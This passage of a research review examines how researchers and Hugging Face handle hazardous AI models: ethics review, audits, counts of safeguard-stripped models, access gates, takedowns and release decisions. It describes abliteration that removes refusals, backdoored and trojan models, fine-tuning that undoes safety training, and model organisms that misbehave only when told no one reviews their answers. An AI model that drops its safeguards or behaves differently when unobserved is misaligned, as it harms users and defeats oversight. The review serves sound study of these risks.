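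The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, and authors often made concessions in their replies that did not appear in the next version. Of the three authors who agreed to interviews, one called the process closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research, and another regarded it as editing. Three people can't represent a field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the larger sample. They also fit Sahoo and colleagues' warning that documenting an ethical concern can become a substitute for acting on it.

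Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose flags from earlier reviews when they resubmit, so that new reviewers can't overlook the problem. This would help if the authors have not yet released the model. They also propose a short ethics submission before the full paper, while the authors can still change their data and experiments. To influence how a group stores a hazardous model's weights, this submission would have to come before training, when many groups don't yet know which conference they will submit to.

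## Audits and surveys of what researchers do about misuse

Conference reviewers flag only a small share of papers, so their flags are weak evidence of how most researchers handle the risk of misuse. To learn more, a few teams have read papers in bulk and recorded what the authors wrote about misuse and did to prevent it, and others have surveyed researchers. The most detailed audit covers a neighbouring field, AI systems that hack computers.

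### Fifty-four papers on hacking agents

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito examined research on offensive AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a cyberattack. The usual setting is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weak points. As with a hazardous model, anyone who gets a copy of such an agent can use it on a target of their own. But the research groups mainly release code and written instructions for a model, not weights.

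To collect the papers, Happe and Cito of TU Wien in Vienna searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Much of this research appears only as preprints, so they also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early works, one of them their own, and kept 19. A paper qualified if its main contribution was an agent that carries out attacks and it reported tests of that agent. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and industry reports.

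They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it had an ethics section, mentioned dual use or gave advice to defenders. The points came from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded the same papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. This review should have caught most coding mistakes, but not flaws in the codebook, because all the coders used the same one.

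Thirty-one papers (57%) mentioned dual use, and 19 of these gave a concrete example or impact. Only 8 papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, which meant telling the affected company about a vulnerability, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 49 papers (91%) described precautions during the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. These precautions protect the laboratory and its immediate surroundings, but they do not prevent harm from a copy of the agent that somebody else runs.

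Happe and Cito judged that ethics review did not apply to 44 of the 54 papers, because the research involved neither human participants nor outside systems. The Common Rule leaves the same gap for stripped models. In another nine papers, a review might have been appropriate, but the researchers didn't mention one.

### How the gap changes with the counting

| What counts | Papers recognising dual use | Papers with a countermeasure | Ratio |
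|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete countermeasures only | 31 | 8 | About 4 to 1 |
| Generic security advice as well | 31 | 18 | About 1.7 to 1 |
| Unreleased code as well, with laboratory precautions counted as recognition | 52 | 38 | About 1.4 to 1 |

(In the paper's own table, the total for the middle row is 17, but the percentage beside it and the subtotals below it give 18.)

Happe and Cito present the last row as the most charitable reading, but its assumptions raise the counts for both countermeasures and recognition of dual use. All unreleased code counts as a countermeasure, and every group that protected its laboratory is assumed to have had dual use in mind. If only the 31 papers that mentioned dual use count as recognizing it, papers with a countermeasure outnumber them and the gap disappears. The headline ratio therefore depends heavily on whether unreleased code counts as a precaution.

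Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, seven reported a concrete countermeasure, another nine gave generic advice, and 15 (48%) offered neither. In total, 52% of these papers offered at least generic advice, compared with 9% of the others, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% compared with 4%), but with so few papers, chance could explain that difference.

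Peer review made no visible improvement. The preprints discussed ethics and dual use about 1.5 times as often as the papers in Scopus, though the sample is too small to be sure the difference is real. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, and only 20 had the separate ethics section that two of the six conferences then required. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist under such rules because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any. Their prediction will be harder to test at USENIX Security now that its ethics appendix is optional.

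### Unreleased code as a sign of caution

Half of the papers, 27, released neither code nor the instructions for the model. The researchers said in only four of these that they were withholding the code or restricting access for security reasons, and in the other 23 they did not mention availability. A group may keep its code private because the code is untidy, the group plans another paper or a company owns the work. Some of the 23 groups may have decided that their agent was too dangerous to share, but readers could not tell that from the papers.

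Of the 27 papers with a code release, 19 mentioned dual use, compared with 12 of the 27 without one. This is weak evidence against the view that groups kept their code private mainly out of caution, because cautious groups should have written more about misuse. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. One possible explanation for it is that publishing an attack tool makes authors feel they have to justify it.

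Another audit, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), treats unreleased code as a failing. It examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks on language technology and defences against them. Its sample is more relevant to hazardous models because it includes research on backdoors, the hidden triggers that some model organisms contain. Forty-one of the papers did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned misuse. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse most often.

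Lent and colleagues classed 36% of the papers as "functionally closed-source" and counted this against them, because defenders can't learn from code they can't get. They also checked for broken links and empty repositories, neither of which is a safety measure. So a group that withheld its code would lower its score in this audit, but would raise its score in the other if it explained why.

Neither audit recorded where the groups kept their files or who could copy them. Authors seldom have a reason to describe this, and a group with careless storage could still write an excellent ethics section. The audits also can't show whether harm followed, because authors usually finish a paper before outsiders could misuse what it describes. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting and don't accuse the group of wrongdoing.

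### Ten alignment papers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a much smaller pilot study of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values. Navaie scored ten papers on five yes-or-no markers. The 95% confidence intervals give the range of true rates consistent with such a small sample.

| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% confidence interval |
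|---|---|---|
| Discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Navaie argues that independent verification can't be common, even at the interval's upper limit of 28%. That is reasonable if only sampling error is considered, but the interval doesn't allow for coding mistakes, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The marker is also harsh, because a paper has to cite a replication, outside audit or external test of its own central claim. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, and it would still score zero if another group confirmed the result a year later.

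Navaie acknowledges that the marker for limitations is easy to meet, because any substantive discussion beyond boilerplate counted. The four papers that reported worst-case results were all about adversarial testing or robustness, so reporting them may be rare in the rest of the field. Navaie is working on a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

The pilot is relevant to how much science loses when a group withholds a dangerous model, although it didn't measure precautions against misuse. If outside checks are as rare as the pilot suggests, the loss is smaller in practice than in principle. However, checks may be rare partly because researchers release so few materials, and ten papers are too few to tell.

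### What "not applicable" can mean

The same checklist answer can have opposite meanings, even though authors' answers look easier to count than the contents of their papers. Under the NeurIPS guidance on the safeguards question, "not applicable" means that the paper poses no misuse risks of the kind the question covers. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses the answer in this sense, because its authors did not expect a high risk of misuse.

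Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also answered "not applicable" in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, though their project was very different. They trained five model organisms, each with a fault that appears only when the model is told that nobody will review its answers. One of the models then fails to warn users of obvious dangers. They explained that any high-risk models "have not been and will not be publicly released", and added that the datasets they shared were too narrow to pose a high risk. Costa and Vicente used the same reasoning in *To Align or Not To Align* (2026). Their explanation merges the two meanings by saying that the paper poses no such risks because they are releasing nothing new except code.

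*DACE* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, answered "yes". The researchers withheld the weights of the model they had trained as an attacker, removed operational details from the collection of attacks they published, and required anyone who wanted the full collection to agree not to misuse it. Kane and colleagues had also kept their risky models private but ticked a different box, so a count of the boxes would put their model organisms in the same category as a project with nothing to withhold. These few papers illustrate the ambiguity, but they are not a sample and can't show how common each meaning is.

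A much larger study, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), found similar problems with ACL's checklist. It analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language technology. In 53% of the main-track checklists, the authors did not report discussing potential risks. Of those who answered "no" to the question about risks, 17.1% left the explanation blank.

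Jinnath and Zhao interpret a "no" as a claim that the work carries no risk. But the question is only whether the authors discussed risks, so some who answered "no" may have seen a risk and left it out. A "yes" is also unreliable, because some authors who gave that answer pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses.

Checking the answers automatically may not help much. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an AI assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers, using 234 papers submitted voluntarily before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. Most authors who responded to a survey afterwards found it useful, but the researchers also showed that an author could get better scores by having an AI rewrite the explanations, even with fabricated content. The assistant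 used GPT-4, and a current model would probably be harder to fool. It would still have only the paper to check against, so it could not verify who had access to a group's server.

### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys can reveal decisions that researchers don't report in their papers. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who work on language technology, conducted between April and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. About 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 32% said they took no steps, and another 23% said they chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse.

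Respondents mostly considered misuse while developing ideas and writing papers, and less after submission or publication. The later period is very important for a hazardous model because the group still has the files and may be deciding whether to post them. Most respondents had an ethics board available, but only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support in preventing harm, which fits the boards' narrow remit.

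These percentages come from only 48 people, most of them in Europe and North America. Another 208 started the survey but did not finish it, and most of those stopped after the opening questions about themselves. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the share of all researchers who take no steps could well be higher than 32%.

An even smaller survey followed in October 2024, when van Miltenburg asked members of ACL's special interest group on generating text about harmful uses of their technology (*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, 2025). The group's mailing list had between 400 and 500 members, and 23 responded. They mentioned disinformation, scams and impersonation, among other harms. One called the question "ridiculous" and compared the technology to matches and hammers. Their suggestions included having ethics boards assess research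 proposals, but also making as much work as possible open source. Van Miltenburg did not report how many respondents gave each answer, and does not regard them as representative.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 11% of surveyed AI researchers were most worried about malicious use and 10% about misuse. Those were among the most common answers, but a researcher who worries about misuse can still leave a model on an unprotected drive. A more useful survey would ask research groups where they keep their checkpoints, who can copy them, and which models they decided not to release.

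## Counts of model repositories, access gates and takedowns

Until someone runs such a survey, the public pages of model hubs are the best evidence of what happens to hazardous models after release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 3 million in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Each model has its own page, called a repository, with its files and usually a description. The uploader decides who may download the model. Hugging Face can intervene later, but usually only after an outsider complains.

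### How a gated repository works

A new Hugging Face repository has no gate, so anyone can download from it. The site's *Gated models* page explains how an author can add one. Visitors then have to log in and agree to share their username and email address with the author before they can download the files.

By default, visitors are approved automatically as soon as they agree, so the gate collects names but turns nobody away. If the author switches to manual approval, each request waits until the author accepts or rejects it. The author can add questions about the visitor's employer, country or purpose, and a checkbox for accepting conditions. The instructions don't mention Hugging Face checking the answers, so a group that wants to confirm that an applicant works at a hospital has to do so itself.

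Hugging Face tells users that authors have "complete control over model access". An author can withdraw a user's access at any time without notice. Rejecting users stops them from asking again, while cancelling their approval puts them back in the queue. The author can also reset a request, which makes the user accept the terms and apply again. All of these prevent further downloads, but they don't affect copies the user has already saved, which run without contacting Hugging Face.

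Some gate settings could let people download models that a university group meant to restrict. Research groups often share an organisation account, and its members bypass the gate unless someone turns on a separate option. A student who joined the account for an unrelated project could download a hazardous model without requesting access. Organisations with a paid subscription can also put a single gate on a whole collection. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, approval then covers every model in the collection, including future ones. Someone approved for a harmless test model would automatically get access to a dangerous one that the group added later.

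### Two counts of uncensored models

Two research teams have tried to count the models on Hugging Face that answer harmful requests. Both call these models "uncensored", a category that can include more than models whose safeguards were removed.

Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing one to test it takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all on a single machine would take about 13 years. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) relied on the models' descriptions, which often name the original model and the training data. They mapped these relationships for 17,104 models. Starting from 1,218 models and 171 datasets whose status they knew, they trained a program to infer the status of the rest. If someone fine-tuned an uncensored model on harmful text, for example, the result is probably uncensored too.

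The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed them all, which suggests that less than about 4% of the identifications were wrong. The program judged about two-thirds of the models it classified to be uncensored, and the 11,598 equal less than 2% of the 700,000. Neither figure is a rate for the whole site, because the program never classified most of the 700,000 and the mapped models were not a random sample.

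For the count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest had appeared on the site between January 2024 and early March 2026. No person checked a sample of the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

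| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| How they found models | Family links to known models and datasets | Search terms and the pages of prolific uploaders |
| What they counted | Language models without adequate safeguards | Models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and copies of them |
| How many they classified | 17,104 models | 17,727 repositories |
| Result | 11,598 models, including compressed copies and blends | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets |
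| Check by people | 84 models, all confirmed | None |

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models, while 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals. Most of the difference comes from compressed copies and blends, which bring 10a Labs' total to 12,182 when they are included.

That close match is partly a coincidence, because the studies used different definitions and periods. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without any moderation. It had more than 19 million downloads, but these are not evidence of demand for models whose safeguards have been removed. 10a Labs excluded models that never had safeguards and anything published before 2024. But its count includes a surge that began in November 2025, after a new tool automated the removal of safeguards. The number of new originals published each month rose from about 89 to about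 338.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This is fewer than 10a Labs found with a wider search, probably because uploaders choose their own tags.

The figure of 3,471 is the most useful for thinking about oversight because it comes closest to the number of times someone stripped a model and published it. But it counts repositories, so if an uploader posted the same weights twice, both copies would be counted.

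### University models in the counts

Neither study gives a figure for universities. 10a Labs distinguished uploaders who remove safeguards from those who repackage other people's models, but did not distinguish academics from hobbyists or companies. Lin and colleagues summarise findings on how people make uncensored models and what they use them for, but not on where the makers work. Longpre and colleagues give a figure for downloads from university accounts, but it covers models of every kind.

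10a Labs found that 61% of the people or groups who published models with safeguards removed had published only one. These could include doctoral students who released a model with a paper, as well as people who tried removing safeguards once at home.

A search for words like "uncensored" would also miss many model organisms. Researchers tend to name a model after their project, and one with a hidden trigger may refuse harmful requests until someone uses the trigger. The biased medical models from Northeastern would probably not appear in either count.

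A better count would begin with papers. A research team could collect every link to a model hub from a year of conference papers and check by hand which ones lead to hazardous models. It could then record whether each model had an access gate and how many copies existed elsewhere. This method would miss models released without a paper, but it would show how university groups release the models they write about.

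The existing counts help in assessing marginal risk, because one more model stripped of its safeguards by a university adds little to the more than 300 that appear each month. They cannot be used to assess models with added dangerous knowledge, because 10a Labs did not measure the knowledge contained in its 3,471 models.

### What remains after one deletion

A group that regrets a release can delete the repository, but other people may have republished the model. Most of the copies that 10a Labs counted are compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, usually with some loss of quality.

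There are 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals, an average of about 2.4 copies for each original. Deleting an original with the average number of copies removes one of 3.4 repositories and leaves about 70% of them. The remaining copies are also the easiest to run at home. The deletion mainly inconveniences people who want the full-precision weights, including researchers who want to check the result.

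Few models have close to the average number of copies, however. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one prolific uploader's 192 originals, or more than nine each. The average for everyone else's originals was about 1.9, and those copies could also be spread very unevenly. For example, if nine originals had no copies and a tenth had 24, the average would still be 2.4, but deleting any of the nine would remove it from the hub completely.

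10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability". This is reasonable for popular models and for the supply as a whole, but it doesn't follow for every model. 10a Labs does not report how many originals had no copies, the figure a university group would most want. An obscure model organism with a few dozen downloads may well disappear when its authors delete it, so deletion is still worth trying.

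Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, and one of them had a public system for requesting models. In principle, Hugging Face could do more by acting against a few such accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand people who remove safeguards. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. Its removal alone would have lowered the average only from 2.4 to 2.1 copies per original. 10a Labs says that copies derived from the account's files remain elsewhere, but doesn't count them.

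Deleting a model from one hub also doesn't remove it from others. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Neither study counts private copies, so the true number of copies is higher than any of these figures.

People sometimes copy models because they expect a takedown. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced a ban on models designed to depict real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short notice period. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. A group withdrawing a hazardous model would do better to delete it before explaining why.

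### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy covers some hazardous models, but its restrictions depend on what the content is for. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the policy as it stood in May 2026. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will write malicious code if someone asks, but its maker may have designed it for fiction or for research on refusals. Most university models, including some dangerous ones, would probably pass this test.

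Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, could reach further. It requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with posting any general-purpose model whose refusals the uploader has just removed. The tracker links the requirement to Australian users in one passage, so it may not apply everywhere. Uploaders also judge for themselves whether they have done enough to comply.

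Hugging Face can disable content and suspend accounts, and it reserves the right to act on new kinds of content as the technology changes. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, lists the options its staff consider when users flag a model as high risk: making it less visible on the site, asking the author to add a gate or make the model private, or disabling access. Asking for a gate would often suit a university model, because the research group could keep sharing it with colleagues.

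Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face does not proactively restrict uncensored models and acts only on reports. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) similarly favours letting users and authors settle disputes and "intervening only when necessary". Reporting a repository with the site's button opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This is fair to the author, who can reply. But a detailed public complaint about a dangerous model can also advertise it, so a worried researcher might do better to write to the authors privately first.

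### How the company has enforced its policy

The best-known early case, in June 2022, involved a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for racist abuse. He let bots running the model post there and put its weights on Hugging Face. The company at first switched off the page's online demonstration but left the files available. After AI researchers protested, it blocked downloads, but people continued to share copies elsewhere. Hugging Face was much smaller then and has since rewritten its content policy, so the case is a poor guide to what it would do now.

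Hugging Face's recent enforcement is hard to predict. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other models with safeguards removed stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's account, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions to download that version's files.

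When Stokel-Walker wrote in November, Hugging Face still hosted another GLM-5.3 derivative whose page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware. This is evidence against the explanation that the company acts on how uploaders advertise a model and not on what the model can do. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one model and not others. It may have received a complaint about the one it removed.

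Specialists disagree about whether the site should host such models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the models to everyone creates obvious risks. He also considers the models useful to people who look for security flaws, according to a Taiwanese summary of the debate, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The same summary reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, wants a middle course in which people can customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

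Hugging Face is better equipped to find malware (harmful programs hidden in a model's files). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company works with a security firm, Protect AI, to scan for malicious code. The scans don't catch everything. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security researcher checked all 3.27 million public models in late November 2026 and found five that carried a Windows trojan or tampered instructions. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and a copy of one was still available on another registry.

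Malware leaves traces in a model's files, so one person could check all of Hugging Face for it. To find out whether a model refuses harmful requests, someone usually has to run it and make one. Checking names and tags is easier, but uploaders can change them in a minute. If Hugging Face began removing everything labelled "uncensored", uploaders would soon drop the label, and counts like those of 10a Labs would become harder to make.

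### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that sets these rules, for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by 4 December. It still needs approval from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Jensen Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and said that Nvidia could help improve the site's safety and model evaluation. He announced no change to the content policy. Nvidia has enough computers to test popular models for missing safeguards, which would make the site less dependent on complaints. It also sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep those models plentiful.

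The US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. This competition review could end in conditions that keep the site open to other companies' models, but it is unlikely to produce rules about hazardous models.

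### What a gate achieves

The main benefit of a gate is that the author can download a list of everyone who asked for access, with their email addresses and the dates of their requests. If a group discovers that its model organism is more harmful than it thought, or that someone has built a product on it by mistake, it can write to everyone on the list. Users who downloaded the model in good faith will probably want to know. A gate therefore offers real protection against accidental use of a faulty model, even when approval is automatic.

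A record of users' email addresses is much less useful against someone who means harm, because that person can open an account under a false name. A research group with only these addresses can ask users to delete a model, but they have signed nothing that the university could enforce. By contrast, when NIH asked 49 users to destroy a genomic dataset, their institutions had agreements with the agency.

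A gate also makes a model somewhat less convenient to get, though neither study compared gated models with open ones. Indirect evidence suggests that convenience matters. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and at least 140 by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in stripped models, around the time they became easier to install. Other things changed in that period too, but the timing suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install. A gate with manual approval might deter some of them, probably more than an automatic gate that takes a few clicks to pass.

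Authors can refuse applicants only under manual approval, and refusals can be hard on honest applicants. Hugging Face lets authors give a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't require one, and a rejected user can't apply again through the gate. One rejected user, who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, therefore posted a public message, *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, on the page of an image model from Meta. It asked Meta to reconsider, saying the model was for robotics research. Managed access, like that *Science* arranged for the toxin data, at least has a committee make these decisions.

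An access gate controls downloads only from its own page. An approved user can compress the model and post the copy without a gate, and people who download that copy may never see the conditions. The conditions are weak protection anyway. Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the openly available uncensored models that power web applications were being used in ways their licences forbid.

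The risk that someone reposts a model rises quickly with the number of people a group approves. If each approved user has a 1% chance of reposting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten users and 63% with 100. The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on how carefully the group chose users. With manual approval, the group could spend a minute looking at each applicant's page and turn away accounts that routinely republish models.

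A reviewer therefore needs more detail than the word "gated" in a paper. The uploader whose model Hugging Face removed in October had put conditions on another stripped model, so a gate doesn't prove that the uploader is cautious. The reviewer would need to know whether approval is manual, who reads the requests, what would lead them to refuse, and who will take over after the student who set up the page graduates. If nobody does, new requests will go unanswered if the gate is manual, or continue to be approved if it is automatic.

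## Cases of research groups deciding what to release

Counts of public models show what people released but seldom show why. A few research groups have explained their release decisions in enough detail to compare. These cases were chosen for their explanations, so they can't show how common any practice is.

### Forty-six models from Nevada

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes 46 models that Young made at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, by removing refusals from ten open-weight models, a process called abliteration. He states that the study needed no IRB review because it involved no human participants or personal data, which is a correct reading of the Common Rule. His ethics statement names no other reviewer, and he is the only author, so he apparently made the release decision alone.

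He released 36 of the models openly, mainly because others had already published stripped versions of the same originals. He placed five models, all made from OLMo 2 32B, under gated access with automatic approval because he had found no public stripped version of that original. He withheld the remaining five, made from Gemma 2 27B, because Google's licence may forbid distributing them.

The licence therefore restricted access more than the concern about misuse did. He withheld only the Gemma models from the public, although he had found other people's stripped versions of the same original model on Hugging Face. Models made from the newer Gemma 4 are openly available because its licence allows it.

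He also published his code, the settings for every run and a record of which harmful prompts each model refused, but not the models' answers. A skilled reader could probably use the code and settings to make a close copy of the withheld Gemma models, whose weights are in private repositories on Hugging Face.

Young gives two scientific reasons for releasing weights as well as settings. Other researchers can repeat his tests on exactly the same models, since rebuilding a model from its settings doesn't always give the same result. People who develop defences also get fixed models to test them on. Both are good reasons for giving the weights to researchers, but neither requires giving them to everyone. Approving each request by hand would have served the same purposes, though it would have taken up his time and caused some delay for the people asking.

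*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a restricted release of models containing hidden faults. Its authors approve each request individually and allow only research use. Microsoft's responsible-AI review approved the release, so the authors were not the only people to consider it. They published the code that generates their training data, reasoning that the attack is easy to reproduce and that the details of detecting it are easier to miss. Someone refused access to the weights could still use that code to train a similar model.

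### The emergent-misalignment releases

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, from the non-profit Truthful AI and several universities, reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their main example was a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so they never had its weights and couldn't have released them. However, they published the 6,000 training examples and a fine-tuned open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters.

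That June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The earlier open models were large and often incoherent, which made them hard to study. Using new training data, such as bad medical advice, Turner's team produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The team also raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%. It released its models, data and code openly to give other researchers better material.

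Other researchers soon used the work of Turner's team. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 model organisms, including six from the team that were trained on bad medical, extreme sports or risky financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gathered 49 datasets from this and related research, including 41 that earlier studies had reported to cause the effect.

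Open data also let outsiders find a weakness in the original experiment's materials. Researchers compare insecure code with a control set of secure code to show that the insecure code causes the harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the two sets share less than 5% of their prompts, so a difference between the resulting models could partly reflect the different prompts. Outsiders needed both files to measure that overlap.

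Researchers who withhold their own models still benefit from other groups' releases. Kane and colleagues kept their risky models private, but they also tested their auditing method on seven model organisms that another group had built. If every group had withheld its models, Kane and colleagues could have tested the method only on faults they had planted themselves or on the few already known in ordinary models.

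The training data are a more lasting concern than the small models because they can also be used to train stronger models, and a collection of 49 datasets makes this easier. But the examples teach general bad behaviour rather than rare technical knowledge, so this release seems much easier to defend than one involving weapons data.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the two teams reviewed the releases beforehand. ICML accepted Betley's paper later in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. By then the training data had been public for months.

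### Models kept private in Granada and Oxford

*The H-Elena Trojan Virus to Infect Model Weights* (2025) describes a language model in which a University of Granada group planted malicious behaviour as a proof of concept. The group released no malicious model or attack script, and described its method only in a limited, redacted form. It says its purposes were academic and defensive, but a group that released such a model could say the same. The project was part of an agreement with Spain's National Institute of Cybersecurity, but the ethics statement doesn't mention a review by the institute or anyone else.

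In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a group from Oxford University, AISI, the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere, tested the practice of leaving data about viruses out of the training of biological AI models. The group trained its own models without this data, then found that further training on it, with less than $80 worth of computing, restored the models' ability to predict how viral proteins behave.

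Maiwald and colleagues withheld all the weights, the datasets they prepared and the fine-tuning code. They considered their conclusion itself an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They published it anyway because developers who rely on the safeguard need to know it is weak, and may need to control access to models or data instead. In their ethics statement, they say they follow ICLR's code of ethics but name no outside reviewer.

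The weights were probably the least dangerous thing the group withheld. The group based its models on ESM-2, a public family of models whose developers kept the viral data and trained for more than three times as many steps. Someone looking for a model of viral proteins would do better to download ESM-2, or one of several other models that handle them better. The fine-tuning code is more sensitive because it might help people reverse the same safeguard in other models. Withholding it gives only limited protection, since the paper includes detailed settings so that others can reproduce the work.

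Two members of the group had worked on a similar study a year earlier. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a public model of genetic sequences on viruses that infect people. They redacted parts of the method and offered the code only "by reasonable request", leaving themselves to decide which requests were reasonable. Their availability notice doesn't mention the weights.

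The ability they restored was weak. On one test of recognising mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, their model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Both biology groups withheld materials even though better tools were available for at least some of the same tasks. Young treated the availability of comparable models as a reason to release his.

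The subject partly explains the difference. A mistake about viruses could be far worse than a mistake about a general-purpose model that many people have already stripped of its safeguards, so with viruses it makes sense to accept a larger loss to science for a smaller reduction in risk. Black's group also noted that its tests covered only some of the ways someone could misuse such a model. A low score on one test is weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

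Withholding a model's weights doesn't stop someone from repeating the work. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) addressed direct misuse and replication separately. To prevent misuse, the researchers kept private the model they had stripped of its safety training. They also withheld the dataset and exact methods to make replication harder, and said they had used standard security practices to protect the weights from theft. The ethics statements from Granada and Oxford don't describe how those groups protect the models they kept.

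### OpenAI's misused version of its own model

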